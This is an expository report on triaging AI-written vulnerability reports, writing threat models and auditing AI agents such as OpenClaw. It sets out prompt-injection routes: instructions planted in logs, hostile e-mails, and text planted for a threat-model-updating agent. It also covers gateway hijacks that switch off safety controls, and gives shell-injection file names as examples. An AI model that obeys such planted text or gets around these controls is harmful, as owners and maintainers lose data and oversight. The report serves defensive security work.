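In 2026 many more people needed to tell valid vulnerability reports from invalid ones, because language models had made reports easy to write. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), an open-source maintainer describes handling 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all AI-written, with several duplicates. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports projects such as Kubernetes, warns that an invalid report can look convincing and take hours or days to evaluate. Its example is a report that an attacker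 can take privileged actions in a program that only an administrator can run. An administrator can already take those actions, so the attacker gains nothing.

*Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) advises projects to publish a threat model that lists the configurations they forbid or do not worry about, so that maintainers can cite it when they decline reports about those configurations. OpenJS's *AI Is Stress Testing Open Source* asks reporters to judge a finding against the project's own threat model instead of generic patterns. CNCF wants scanners to read the latest threat model before anyone files a report. It also suggests that maintainers give a language model the threat model and the report, and ask which part of the threat model, if any, the vulnerability compromises. A reporter who thinks an exclusion is wrong should open a discussion about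 the threat model instead of filing a bug.

How much this helps is uncertain. CNCF gives no figures for how many reports a published threat model prevents. The maintainer in Adventures in Nodeland still receives reports that a quick read of the threat model would have ruled out, and spends much of the time getting an agent to write long explanations for the reporter's AI. Some reporters and bots keep escalating until a maintainer gives in.

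The mix of vulnerability reports is also changing. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program cURL, ended its paid bug bounty in January 2026 because of low-quality AI reports, but Infosecurity Magazine writes that the problem has since shifted to the volume of relevant findings. A threat model does not reduce the number of real vulnerabilities, and maintainers need time and money to deal with them. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, reports that AI and cloud companies put up $12.5 million in March 2026 to help maintainers triage and fix reported vulnerabilities, with Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF managing the money.

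### Judging a report about a redirected token

Magpie's maintainers judge each report by asking questions in a fixed order, and the first "yes" decides the outcome. They illustrate this with a report about the adapter for GitLab, a site that hosts source code. According to the report, the adapter follows a redirect to another host and sends the user's token there, so a network attacker gets the token. The table applies Magpie's questions to this report in order.

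| Question | If yes | The redirected token |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exactly match a known non-finding? | Close | No. The list is still empty. |
| Is the component unsupported? | Close | No. Magpie supports the GitLab adapter. |
| Does it need an unsupported configuration? | Close | No. It can happen in ordinary use. |
| Does the fault lie in a dependency that Magpie uses as documented? | Close | No, if the adapter itself forwards the token. |
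| Does the attacker need control of a trusted input? | Close | No. Magpie does not trust the content of a server's response. |
| Does the attacker need a capability that the threat model excludes? | Close | No. Network attackers are on the list. |
| Have the maintainers disclaimed the property? | Close | No. |
| Does it break a claimed property? | Accept | Yes. The GitLab adapter is one of the eight tools that must not forward credentials to another site. The severity is critical. |
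| Does none of the above apply? | Escalate | The maintainers never reach this question. |

The question about the attacker's capabilities is harder to answer than the example suggests. Magpie excludes attackers who can break TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, which arguably rules out anyone inserting a redirect. But if the real server itself redirects the adapter to an unencrypted address, anyone on the network path can read the token.

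The question about dependencies could also change the verdict. If the library that makes the web requests forwarded the token, contrary to its documentation, the maintainers might close the report as someone else's bug, even though the user's token would still have been exposed.

If the same leak occurred in an adapter outside the eight, it would break no claim and match no exclusion, so the report would go to the maintainers as a gap in the threat model, and they would have to revise the model. A narrow claim therefore creates some extra work for the maintainers, but it does not get the report dismissed. Magpie also forbids closing any report because of an "assumption" or "inferred" claim.

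### Testing the threat model on old bugs

Before publishing the October draft, the maintainers tested it on about 40 items from the project's history. They routed the items through the questions blind, presumably without seeing how the project had handled each one. Magpie has published no security advisories, so the items were issues, proposed changes and alerts from a code scanner. A project such as the workflow tool n8n, with 57 advisories in OWASP's survey, would have more material for such a test.

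Three exclusions in the draft would have dismissed problems that the project had already fixed. Human reviewers then found two more that would have closed reports about properties Magpie documents. The maintainers narrowed all five.

| Draft exclusion | What it would have closed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for developing Magpie are unsupported. | A program that runs Magpie's evaluations followed links to files outside the sandbox. | Backtest |
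| Rules that forbid certain actions are only advisory. | Rules meant to stop the agent from writing to files had no effect. | Backtest |
| The limits on who may call vetted-ops, which runs a fixed list of operations outside the sandbox, are not a security boundary. | The agent could edit the policy file that controls vetted-ops. | Backtest |
| The program that manages containers is not a security boundary. | One project could see or control another project's containers. | Review |
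| Failures in dependencies are outside the threat model. | A malicious dependency could get past Magpie's own containment. | Review |

Each draft exclusion was partly right. One, for example, excluded reports about rules described as advisory. The rules for shell commands are advisory, but the agent software enforces the rules for its own file-editing tools. The draft wording covered both, so it would have excluded valid reports about the enforced rules.

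Mistakes in a threat model's exclusions are more dangerous than mistakes in its claims because maintainers check the exclusions first. If an exclusion is too broad, they close a report without asking whether the bug violates a claim, and the bug stays. If a claim is too broad, they accept a report they could have declined, which wastes their time but leaves nobody exposed. CNCF's advice that scanners should read the threat model first makes bad exclusions more dangerous, since a scanner that applies one will drop the finding before any maintainer sees it.

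Magpie may still have a problem of this kind. The maintainers say they don't guarantee that the language model will follow its instructions, but they also claim that a project's settings cannot weaken the safety rules, which only the language model enforces. If someone reported that a setting had weakened those rules, a maintainer could read the disclaimer literally and close the report without considering the claim. The backtest would catch this only if a past report had raised the same issue.

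Magpie's 40-item test would be modest even with fresh reports. A threat model that wrongly closed one valid report in twenty would still make no mistakes on 40 valid reports about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). Magpie's items were not fresh, because the maintainers rewrote the exclusions until the threat model gave the right results for them. It is reassuring that no fixed item now leads to a dismissal, but this is weak evidence of how the threat model would handle new kinds of reports.

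The backtest also exposed gaps in the claims. Five old problems violated none of the draft's claims, including a specially written comment that crashed a statistics page and a settings file that passed one maintainer's preferences on to every contributor. The maintainers added a claim for each problem.

Attackers also have reason to target a threat model's exclusions. The STRIDE tables in Magpie's appendix include the threat of a reporter planting text in a discussion, such as "the team agreed this is by design", in the hope that the agent updating the threat model will copy it into the list of known non-findings. Every later report of the same bug would then be dismissed at the first question. Magpie's rules require each entry on that list to cite an exclusion already in the document. The maintainers also rerun every proposed change to the threat model against the reports the project has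 fixed in the past. If the change would dismiss any of those reports, they reject it and may fix it only by narrowing the text.

### Tying claims to automated tests

Magpie's checks catch many errors in the text of the threat model, but they do not show that the software still behaves as the text describes. For example, the threat model for *EverythingOS*, noisyloop's framework for building agents, had marked some findings as resolved when they were not. The project downgraded them after a verification audit.

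The largest open item in EverythingOS shows how such an error can arise. All of the framework's agents share one process and one area of memory, so a compromised agent can reach the others. The repository contains a component called `IsolatedAgentRunner`, whose name suggests that it prevents this, but no other code calls it. A reviewer who searched the source for an isolation feature would find it and might well record the protection as present. The threat model now lists per-agent isolation as a critical gap that is "not implemented". As noisyloop explains, the framework's rule that high-risk agents need a person's approval therefore holds for uncompromised agents and accidents, but not for an agent that an attacker has taken over.

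EverythingOS now has an automated gate that blocks a code change unless every control marked as done in the threat model is backed by a test or an audit. This makes it harder for the document and the code to diverge unnoticed. But a test that started `IsolatedAgentRunner` by itself and confirmed that it isolates an agent could keep passing even if no real agent ever ran inside it, and audits go out of date. The gate also can't catch threats that nobody wrote down, and the student teams that Scandariato and colleagues studied missed most of the threats in the systems they analysed.

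The mail agent's maintainers made a similar mistake. Their test checks that only one function can start a shell, but the "always allow" button broke the promise without changing that. A better test would approve a harmless command, propose a different one using the same program, and fail if the second command ran without a click. That test would have failed as soon as someone added the button. The maintainers would then have had to drop the feature or rewrite the promise, and the owners would have heard about it.

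A test listed in a threat model can be weaker than it looks. Magpie's maintainers promise that its tools send no usage data home and have an automated check for this, but the check covers only some of the tools and is advisory by default. They state both limits next to the claim, and any project that cites a test in its threat model should do the same.

Automated tools can also look for new threats each time the code changes. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026), written by the makers of a scanner called TITO, describes running it on every proposed change. The scanner compares the threats it finds before and after the change, shows the developer only the new ones, and can block the change if one is serious enough. On a sample agent with five tools, a scan took about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. If the mail agent's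 maintainers gave the model a new tool for deleting files, a scan like this might show them the new danger before release.

Leath and Huang report that developers who see these comparisons start adding checks earlier, but they give no figures, and they have an interest in the tool's success. TITO reads source code, so it covers only the lowest three of MAESTRO's seven layers. It can't yet detect when a written threat model has gone out of date, though its makers plan to add this. It can also produce more advice than a small team can use. It generated 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent.

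Checks that run on each code change will not run if the company that hosts the mail agent's model replaces it overnight. The maintainers could run their hostile-message tests every night against the live model, which would catch some changes in its behaviour within a day. Another assumption in the threat model is that owners read each command before they approve it. Testing the software cannot show whether that is still true, so the maintainers would have to ask the owners or watch them work.

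## How an independent security audit works

The mail agent's maintainers wrote both the threat model for version 2.0 and the tests that support it. Independent auditors, who had no part in either, try to break the guarantees in the threat model. Suppose the maintainers win a grant and hire a security firm for two weeks. The audit goes through the stages below, although auditors move back and forth between the middle ones.

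| Stage | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The threat model, past bug reports, the maintainers' own worries | A written list of what the firm will and will not examine |
| Choosing the version | Access to the repository | One commit that every finding refers to |
| Manual reading | Source code, design documents, someone to answer questions | Suspected flaws |
| Static analysis | Source code and rules that describe risky patterns | A list of suspect lines, many of them harmless |
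| Fuzzing | A working build and sample inputs | Crashes, with the inputs that caused them |
| Exploit attempts | A test installation and the suspected flaws | Working attacks, and a shorter list of suspicions |
| Severity rating | Confirmed flaws and the threat model | A ranking |
| Draft report | Ranked findings | Recommended fixes that the maintainers can dispute |
| Fixes | The draft report | Code changes and new tests |
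| Fix review | The code changes | A status for each finding |
| Publication | The final report and the client's consent | A document that strangers can read |

### Agreeing on scope, version and time

An audit of open-source software sometimes begins with an offer. In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, Derek, writing as the founder of OSTIF, a group that helps open-source projects with audits, offered a free review to the community behind vLLM, a model server. He proposed discussing its current practices and needs before planning anything. Patch the Planet, an initiative that OpenAI built with the security firm Trail of Bits, also starts by consulting the maintainer, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). One maintainer quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* used the first conversation to point out which parts of the code had received less attention.

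A threat model settles much of an audit's scope in advance. For the mail agent, the top priority is checking that no command reaches the shell without the owner's approval. The auditors spend the most days on the code that opens attachments because it is new in 2.0. The hosting company's servers are out of scope because the maintainers cannot give anyone access to them, and malware on the owner's computer is out of scope because the threat model excludes it.

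A threat model can also treat the auditors' client as an attacker. WhatsApp's Private Processing sends messages to a language model on Meta's servers, for example to summarise them, and Meta promises that it cannot read them. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the service relies on trusted execution environments, parts of a machine that the hardware seals off from whoever operates it. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports that a malicious server could issue invalid tokens in the system meant to keep users anonymous. Most audits would treat the client's server as trusted, so they would not report this.

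Auditors choose one commit so that the code does not change while they read it. NCC Group (2025), another security firm that reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries, took the latest snapshots of two repositories at the start of its review. In fast-moving projects, the audited commit is soon out of date. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, began in November 2025 and had more than 80,000 commits by 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). That averages more than 3,600 commits every two weeks.

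Auditors also need access to a running system and to people who can answer questions about it. NCC Group's consultants could use deployments in development environments, and Meta's employees answered their questions in a dedicated chat group. The mail agent's auditors would want a test mailbox, a key for the hosted model and a maintainer who replies the same day.

The length of an audit varies widely. CyberInsider puts NCC Group's work at 115 person-days, and Trail of Bits lists 12 weeks of effort for its own review of Private Processing. A project in Patch the Planet gets one engineer for a full week. NCC Group calls its review "best effort" and time-boxed, and says no review of this kind could be exhaustive even with more time.

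### Reading, scanning, fuzzing and attacking

An auditor reading code usually starts where a stranger's data comes in and follows it to the places where it could do harm. In the mail agent, one path starts with an attachment's file name. The agent calls an outside library to turn the file into text, and the library pastes the file name into a shell command. The shell treats a semicolon as the start of a new command, so a file called `invoice;reboot` would restart the computer without the approval window appearing. The maintainers' test for other ways to start a shell misses this because it searches only their own code.

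Paths like this often cross several files. Endor Labs, a security vendor, found this when it traced six flaws in OpenClaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026), the vendor believes that scanners designed for ordinary web applications miss the flow from a model's output to a tool.

Static analysis tools search code for risky patterns without running it. An auditor of the mail agent could use a rule to list every call that can start a shell, including calls in libraries, and then read each one. A project can keep running some of these scans after the audit ends. Trail of Bits, for example, added its scanner for automated build scripts to python.org's own checks and fixed everything it flagged (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). Variant analysis starts from vulnerabilities that are already public. In the version OpenAI describes,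 a pipeline extracts the pattern of each old flaw, searches a codebase for similar ones, and uses language models to reject likely false positives and duplicates before an engineer confirms the rest.

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and records the crashes. Setting one up has traditionally taken a lot of work, because engineers need builds that detect memory errors, a stock of sample inputs, and harnesses, which are small programs that feed each input to one part of the code. Trail of Bits reports that the model GPT-5.5-Cyber built all of this for a heavily reviewed C library in under a day, and estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks. The estimate comes from a programme the firm runs with the model's developer.

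Fuzzing suits the mail agent's attachment code, but the file-name flaw does not cause a crash. To catch it, the harness would have to stop whenever a shell starts without a recorded approval, a condition the auditors would take from the threat model. When nobody has written down the correct behaviour, engineers can give the same inputs to several programs that implement the same standard and investigate any differences in their outputs. Trail of Bits used this method to find a flaw in PyCA, a Python cryptography library.

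An auditor determines whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it. For example, the auditor might email `invoice;reboot` to the test mailbox and see the machine restart. Flaws that depend on the model's reply may need dozens of attempts.

An audit's result also depends on the configuration tested. In the paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. OpenClaw complains that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as default behaviour. An auditor can learn something useful by attacking an unusual configuration, but the report has to describe the setup prominently.

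### From a finding to a published report

Auditors usually rate a flaw's severity by how much harm it can do and how hard it is to exploit. The file-name flaw needs only an e-mail address and lets a stranger run any command, so the auditor rates it high. Written definitions help, though they can overlap. OpenClaw's published security programme defines critical flaws as remote code execution, authentication bypass or mass exposure of data, and aims to fix them in 7 days. It defines high flaws as those with a significant impact on a single user, and aims to fix them in 30 days. The file-name flaw would fit both definitions, because it gives a stranger remote code execution on one owner's computer at a time.

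Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance, and that PyCA's security documentation was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives.

The maintainers can object to findings in the draft report. The mail agent's maintainers argue that this finding should not count against them, because their threat model lists flaws in outside conversion libraries as something the agent does not protect against. The auditor replies that the fault is in the mail agent, because callers are supposed to clean file names first, according to the library's manual. The auditor also asks them to reword that row of the threat model, because it seems to excuse a breach of their central promise. The maintainers correct both the threat model and the code.

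The maintainers' first fix removes semicolons from file names. In the fix review, the auditor sends a file called `$(reboot)`, which the shell also treats as a command, and the computer restarts again. The auditor marks the finding "partially resolved". The maintainers then switch to a conversion library that never uses a shell, and the auditor marks the finding "resolved" and records the commit. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) has about eight pages of fix review results and a separate appendix that defines the status categories.

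Fixes can also break other things. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports a study by Trail of Bits of its own process, covering more than 130 changes that maintainers had merged. The study found 21 regressions, of which 16 affected how the software functions and none broke a security protection. Many findings reach a fix review slowly or not at all. According to Trail of Bits' public dashboard for Patch the Planet, which covers 72 codebases, engineers had reported 2,055 issues and written patches for 679, and maintainers had accepted 472.

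Audit reports are normally published after the issues are fixed. Trail of Bits dates its WhatsApp review August 2025, and CyberInsider (2026) dates the public disclosure 7 April 2026. According to the same article, Meta addressed all the issues before it released the feature.

### OpenClaw's threat model and security programme

OpenClaw is a real agent similar to the mail agent. It runs on its owner's devices, takes messages from services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run shell commands, read files and send messages as the owner. Everything passes through a local server called the gateway. Owners can also install skills, add-ons that other people publish on a marketplace called ClawHub.

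The 4 February 2026 draft of OpenClaw's *Threat Model (MITRE ATLAS)* combines data flow diagrams with ATLAS tactics. It defines five trust boundaries: who may contact the agent, the separation between conversations, tool execution, outside content, and the supply of skills. It names 22 threats and gives the current controls, remaining risk and recommendations for each. The maintainers rate the remaining risk as critical for four threats, and they admit that their defence against direct prompt injection detects attacks but does not block them.

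The part on exclusions is much weaker. It contains only a statement that nothing is explicitly out of scope, so auditors get no help deciding what to skip and bug reporters can't tell which attackers the project does not defend against.

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, leads the project's security programme. It has four phases: an open threat model, a public roadmap, a review of the entire codebase, and a formal process for vulnerability reports. The plan for the code review is more useful for scoping than the threat model. It lists 15 areas and, for most of them, gives the location in the source and a reason to look there. For example, it includes `src/auto-reply/` because all user input enters there. The plan combines manual reading, automated scanning, attacks on a running system and a review of trust boundaries, and allows about eight weeks including preparation.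 The maintainers promise to fix critical and high findings before disclosure, publish a summary afterwards, and provide the full report on request.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an outside industry body, has also modelled threats to OpenClaw, using MAESTRO and tying the threats to source files. One threat it rates high is that session logs keep full conversations on disk indefinitely unless someone rotates them. The closest entry in OpenClaw's draft concerns an attacker who gets the agent to reveal a conversation by asking it.

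### The flaws that outside researchers found first

By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the owner's computer, which OpenClaw's draft lists as a control against attackers who scan the internet for gateways. The day before the draft's date, researchers at DepthFirst disclosed a way around this control. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from a link and sent the owner's stored token to that address without checking it. A malicious web page could collect the token, then use the owner's browser to reach the local gateway, switch off safety controls and run commands. Version 2026.1.29 had already fixed the flaw.

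Three weeks later Oasis Security reported another route through the browser, which The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) describes. Browsers let any website open a WebSocket, a two-way connection, to a program on the visitor's own computer. A script on the attacker's page connected to the gateway this way and guessed its password, because the gateway did not limit attempts from the local machine. The script then registered itself as a trusted device, which the gateway also approved for local connections without asking the owner. OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, in under 24 hours.

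More reports followed, including eight that a researcher called coygeek filed on 19 March. *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day* (oolong-tea-2026, 2026) says that each came with a proposed fix and concerned a different trust boundary. All eight scored at least 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, a common severity scale, where 9.0 is the threshold for critical. Corgea, a security scanning vendor, has since listed 100 advisories for OpenClaw, although some are marked as duplicates.

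### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026 OpenClaw announced that it had completed a "broad" security audit by Trail of Bits under Patch the Planet. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities in 27 private advisories, with 2 rated high, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. It is an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's announcement, which makes it a weak source for exact numbers. It does not explain the difference between 24 and 27, which duplicates might account for.

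The research relied on workflows using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Trail of Bits' experts then reviewed the results. In reviews across Patch the Planet, engineers reproduce the evidence, compare each finding with the project's documentation and threat model, remove duplicates and reassess severity before a maintainer sees anything. Trail of Bits works closely with OpenAI, which has been in talks to buy the firm, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*.

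ClawBeat does not mention which commit the engineers audited, how many hours they spent or which components they covered. The programme usually provides one engineer for a week, which would be very little for a project with a gateway, three apps and a marketplace, so OpenClaw may have received more. Without knowing the scope, a reader who sees no findings for the iOS app, for example, cannot tell whether engineers examined it.

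The fixes are in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33 LTS, a long-term support release for people who want fewer changes. ClawBeat writes that these versions repair all "actionable" issues, so the maintainers may have decided not to act on others.

The recurring causes are more informative than the count. One was that permissions did not carry over correctly when an agent handled a request in several steps. For example, a guest in a group chat may be allowed to ask questions but not to run commands. If the agent passes the guest's request to a helper agent that runs with the owner's permissions, the restriction no longer applies.

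Another cause was that the software had several internal names for the same thing. For example, an owner who blocked a person's phone number might not have blocked that person's username. In other cases the program checked one resource or action and then used a different one. The audit also showed that OpenClaw needs to recheck permissions during long tasks, since an owner may withdraw someone's access partway through.

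A fuzzer that looks for crashes would probably miss all of these flaws, because the program keeps running normally while it does something the owner has forbidden. To find them, someone has to know the intended permission rules.

### Setting the flaws against the February threat model

The next table compares what the draft contained with flaws from the months after the draft and the causes from the audit. The last column is a matter of judgement where a flaw fits an entry only loosely.

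| Flaw | What the February draft contained | Anticipated? |
|---|---|---|
| A website guesses the gateway's password and registers as a trusted device. | Local-only connections as a control against scanning. No attacker who works through the owner's browser. | No |
| An attacker writes instructions into the logs, which the agent reads when it troubleshoots. | Indirect prompt injection through web pages, e-mails and webhooks (automatic messages from other services). No mention of logs. | The threat, but not this route |
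| Attackers can make the gateway tool and the image tool send requests to addresses they should not reach. | Protection against such requests in the tool that fetches web pages. | The threat, but not in these tools |
| OpenClaw accepts webhooks from two telephone services without authenticating them. | Spoofed senders, with identity checks in each channel as the control. | The threat, but not the missing check |
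| A model under an attacker's influence changes protected settings. | Tampering with settings, at medium risk because it "requires local access". | The threat, but not this route |
| Plugin installation can continue after a security scan fails. | Malicious skills, with better scanning as a planned control. | The threat, but not the failure of the control |
| Permissions get lost in multi-step requests or remain after the owner withdraws them. | No matching threat. | No |

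The Hacker News reports the log flaw, and Infosecurity Magazine covers the flaws in the tools and webhooks. The security company Snyk describes the change to protected settings, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) records the failed scans. The last row comes from ClawBeat's account of the audit.

The draft's list of threats proved more accurate than its list of controls. Attackers did use prompt injection, and Infosecurity Magazine describes malicious skills on ClawHub as a particular worry. But the researchers repeatedly found that a control was missing or did not apply. The maintainers rated the risk of tampering with settings too low, at medium, because they assumed an attacker would need access to the computer, but the agent itself already had that access.

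The threats missed in the first and last rows have little to do with language models. Huang argues that STRIDE overlooks threats specific to AI, but a team working mainly from a catalogue of attacks on AI may overlook threats common to all software. If the maintainers had used STRIDE to consider spoofing at the gateway, and asked who else could open a connection from the same computer, they might have thought of the browser.

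The audit may help with this if the maintainers add the causes to the threat model. The next auditor could then test a claim such as "withdrawing a person's access takes effect at once, including for tasks already running."

### Reviews with and without the maintainers

The two reviews of WhatsApp's service had far more time than most open-source projects can expect. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Meta engaged the firm in late January 2025, and the report was published on 27 August. The firm's cryptography, hardware and AI teams worked mostly from source code and retested the fixes. For the other review, Trail of Bits sent six consultants, who analysed the design, tested the infrastructure and reviewed the code.

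heise online's *Writing Help* adds NCC Group's 21 findings to Trail of Bits' 28 and gives a total of 49 vulnerabilities. Any weakness that both firms reported would count twice in that sum, and 12 of Trail of Bits' findings were informational, a label that auditors generally use for observations with no immediate risk. Its 8 high findings matter more. In one, the proof that a server sends to show which software it runs carried no guarantee of freshness, so an attacker might be able to pass off an old proof as a current one.

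*The Open Source AI Series* is a security health check of 25 popular AI projects by Alpha-Omega, the funder behind the threat-model rubric that Magpie uses. The reviewers did not coordinate with the maintainers beforehand. They read code for traditional vulnerabilities and for the problems on OWASP's 2024 list for language models. They also looked at whether each project used static analysis, fuzzing and automated dependency updates, how actively its maintainers reviewed changes, and how it had handled past vulnerabilities. Their findings included ten issues specific to AI.

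When reviewers work without the maintainers, the maintainers cannot steer them away from embarrassing code, and projects that would never ask for an audit still get one. But the reviewers cannot ask the maintainers what they meant to promise, and the project may have no threat model. Alpha-Omega reported the flaws privately and does not publicly attribute findings to individual projects, so users of the 25 projects can learn which kinds of weakness are common in AI projects but not which were found in the one they installed.

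Tokarev and Itach (2026), of the security company Cyera, report ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*. They could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, so the company VulnCheck assigned the public identifiers. On 1 June 2026 they checked a current build and found five of the ten still unpatched. They published in August to accompany a conference talk. Nobody from the project had agreed a scope or disputed a severity rating. The researchers' own check was the only review of the fixes, and it applies only to the build they tested, so anyone running a later build has to look up each of the five remaining flaws.

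## What an audit can miss

Suppose the mail agent's auditors finish their fix review and mark every finding "resolved". This means only that the maintainers repaired the flaws the auditors reported, though owners may take it to mean that no flaws remain. The auditors had two weeks, did not examine the hosting company's servers, and may have missed flaws that another firm would have noticed. The maintainers have changed the code since then. The agent's response to a hostile message also depends on a model, whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading the agent's code.

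### Time, scope and later changes

Auditors usually stop when their time runs out, and many flaws may remain. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes professional testers attacking one large environment of ordinary computer systems, not AI software. Together they found 49 flaws, but no tester found more than 13. They reported valid flaws throughout the time allowed, and would probably have slowed down towards the end if few flaws had remained.

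The best evidence on components excluded from audits also comes from outside AI. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, and both the thefts and many of the audits are public. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares 23,818 published audit findings with 218 attacks from January 2022 to March 2026. In 105 of the attacks (48%), the victim had at least one earlier public audit. Nine of the twelve largest of these 105 attacks resulted from something that contract auditors do not normally examine, such as stolen keys or deceived staff.

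The largest was the theft of about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. Attackers tricked the people who approve its transactions into signing a disguised change to the contract that held the funds. Auditors had examined the contract but not the approval interface. An audit of the mail agent could have the same gap if it covered the function that starts the shell but not the code that displays commands in the approval window. The harmful part of a long command might then run off the edge of the window, where the owner wouldn't see it.

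In the other three cases the flaw was in contract code, which auditors do read. According to Beyer, the project had changed the code after the audit, the agreed scope had excluded the affected part, or the reviewers had not fully worked through every path. Beyer works for an audit firm, which has an interest in blaming scope, although the last explanation means that auditors missed something.

An audit goes out of date quickly as the code changes. The report on version 2.0 of the mail agent is still accurate about that version, but after the maintainers add the "always allow" button in 2.1, owners no longer have the protection it describes. An owner can find some of these changes by listing the files that differ between the audited commit and the installed one, but the list will not include changes to the hosted model.

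### Estimating what two auditors left behind

If two auditors examine the same version separately, the overlap between their lists of findings gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. This method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch already carry a mark.

Say one auditor finds 12 flaws in the mail agent, the other finds 10, and 4 flaws are on both lists. The second auditor found 4 of the first auditor's 12, which is a third. If the second auditor finds about a third of all flaws, then those 10 flaws are about a third of the total:

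$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

One auditor found 12 flaws and the other found 10, with 4 in common, so together they found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30, so about 12 remain. This total is very sensitive to the overlap. It would be 40 with 3 flaws in common and 24 with 5.

The calculation needs both lists in full. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), a paper on inspecting products, requires the number of defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. For the mail agent these are 8, 6 and 4. The inspectors must also work independently. For software, both auditors must examine the same commit and scope, every finding must be real, and someone must match the lists correctly, which is hard when one auditor reports a cause and the other a symptom.

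The formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the mail agent really has 60 flaws, and each auditor has a 0.6 probability of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 0.1 probability of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each auditor finds 11 flaws, and about 4 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is again about 30, half the true number, so the auditors would expect about 12 flaws to remain when there are 42. The estimate can instead be too high if the auditors divide the work between them, because this reduces the number of flaws they both find.

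The penetration testers' results fit a mixture of easy and hard flaws. Most testers found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

Some flaws may be missed by every method in use, and the formula cannot count those. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compares tools that search ordinary web applications for exposed passwords and keys. Of 194 known credentials, 27 were missed by every tool and found only through manual analysis.

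### How much reviewers and tools differ

Experiments with planted flaws, also from outside AI, suggest that a single reviewer often misses a given flaw. In *Less is More* (2022), 37% of participants found one planted flaw during code review and 53% found another. It would take five independent reviewers to have a 90% chance of catching the harder one. *Defying the Odds* (2024) reports a smart-contract exercise in which 28 of 35 participants found no valid flaw. Paid auditors working for weeks would probably do better than these participants.

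Tools for auditing agents differ just as much in what they find. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that maps how an agent's parts connect, then runs attacks along the suspicious paths. The paper compares it with two existing tools on Langflow, a program for building agents, and Aider, a coding assistant.

| Tool | Confirmed flaws in Langflow | Confirmed flaws in Aider |
|---|---|---|
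| AgentLens | 11 | 8 |
| AgentFuzz | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Audit | 0 | 3 |

A maintainer who had run only AgentFuzz on Aider, or only Agent Audit on Langflow, could have published a clean result. Yet *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reports that the tool found 40 of 42 flaws in a benchmark its makers had built, while the general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11. In both comparisons the testers' own tool far outperformed the others, so a tool's score on its makers' benchmark is a poor guide to what it will find elsewhere.

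The same reviewer can give different answers about the same code. Lv and colleagues asked the model Claude Opus 4.6 three times to look for 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, and it found 0, 2 and 2 of them. Their own tool, which uses the same model in a more structured way, found 15.

### Testing behaviour that lies in the model

A hostile message can get the mail agent to leak a bank statement even though every line of the agent's code works as intended. Auditors can only sample this kind of behaviour, by sending hostile messages and counting how many succeed.

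Suppose they send 300 and none succeeds. If each attempt has probability $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

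By the rule of three, if 300 attempts all fail, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. A higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

Even at a true success rate of 0.5%, a stranger who later sent 300 messages of the same kind would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

The rule also applies only to the kind of attack that the auditors sampled. For example, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios for the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In each, a model uses tools for a task and reads text that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. The attack succeeds if the model then makes a specific unrelated tool call. The attackers are 16 cooperating AI agents that try out texts, share notes and revise.

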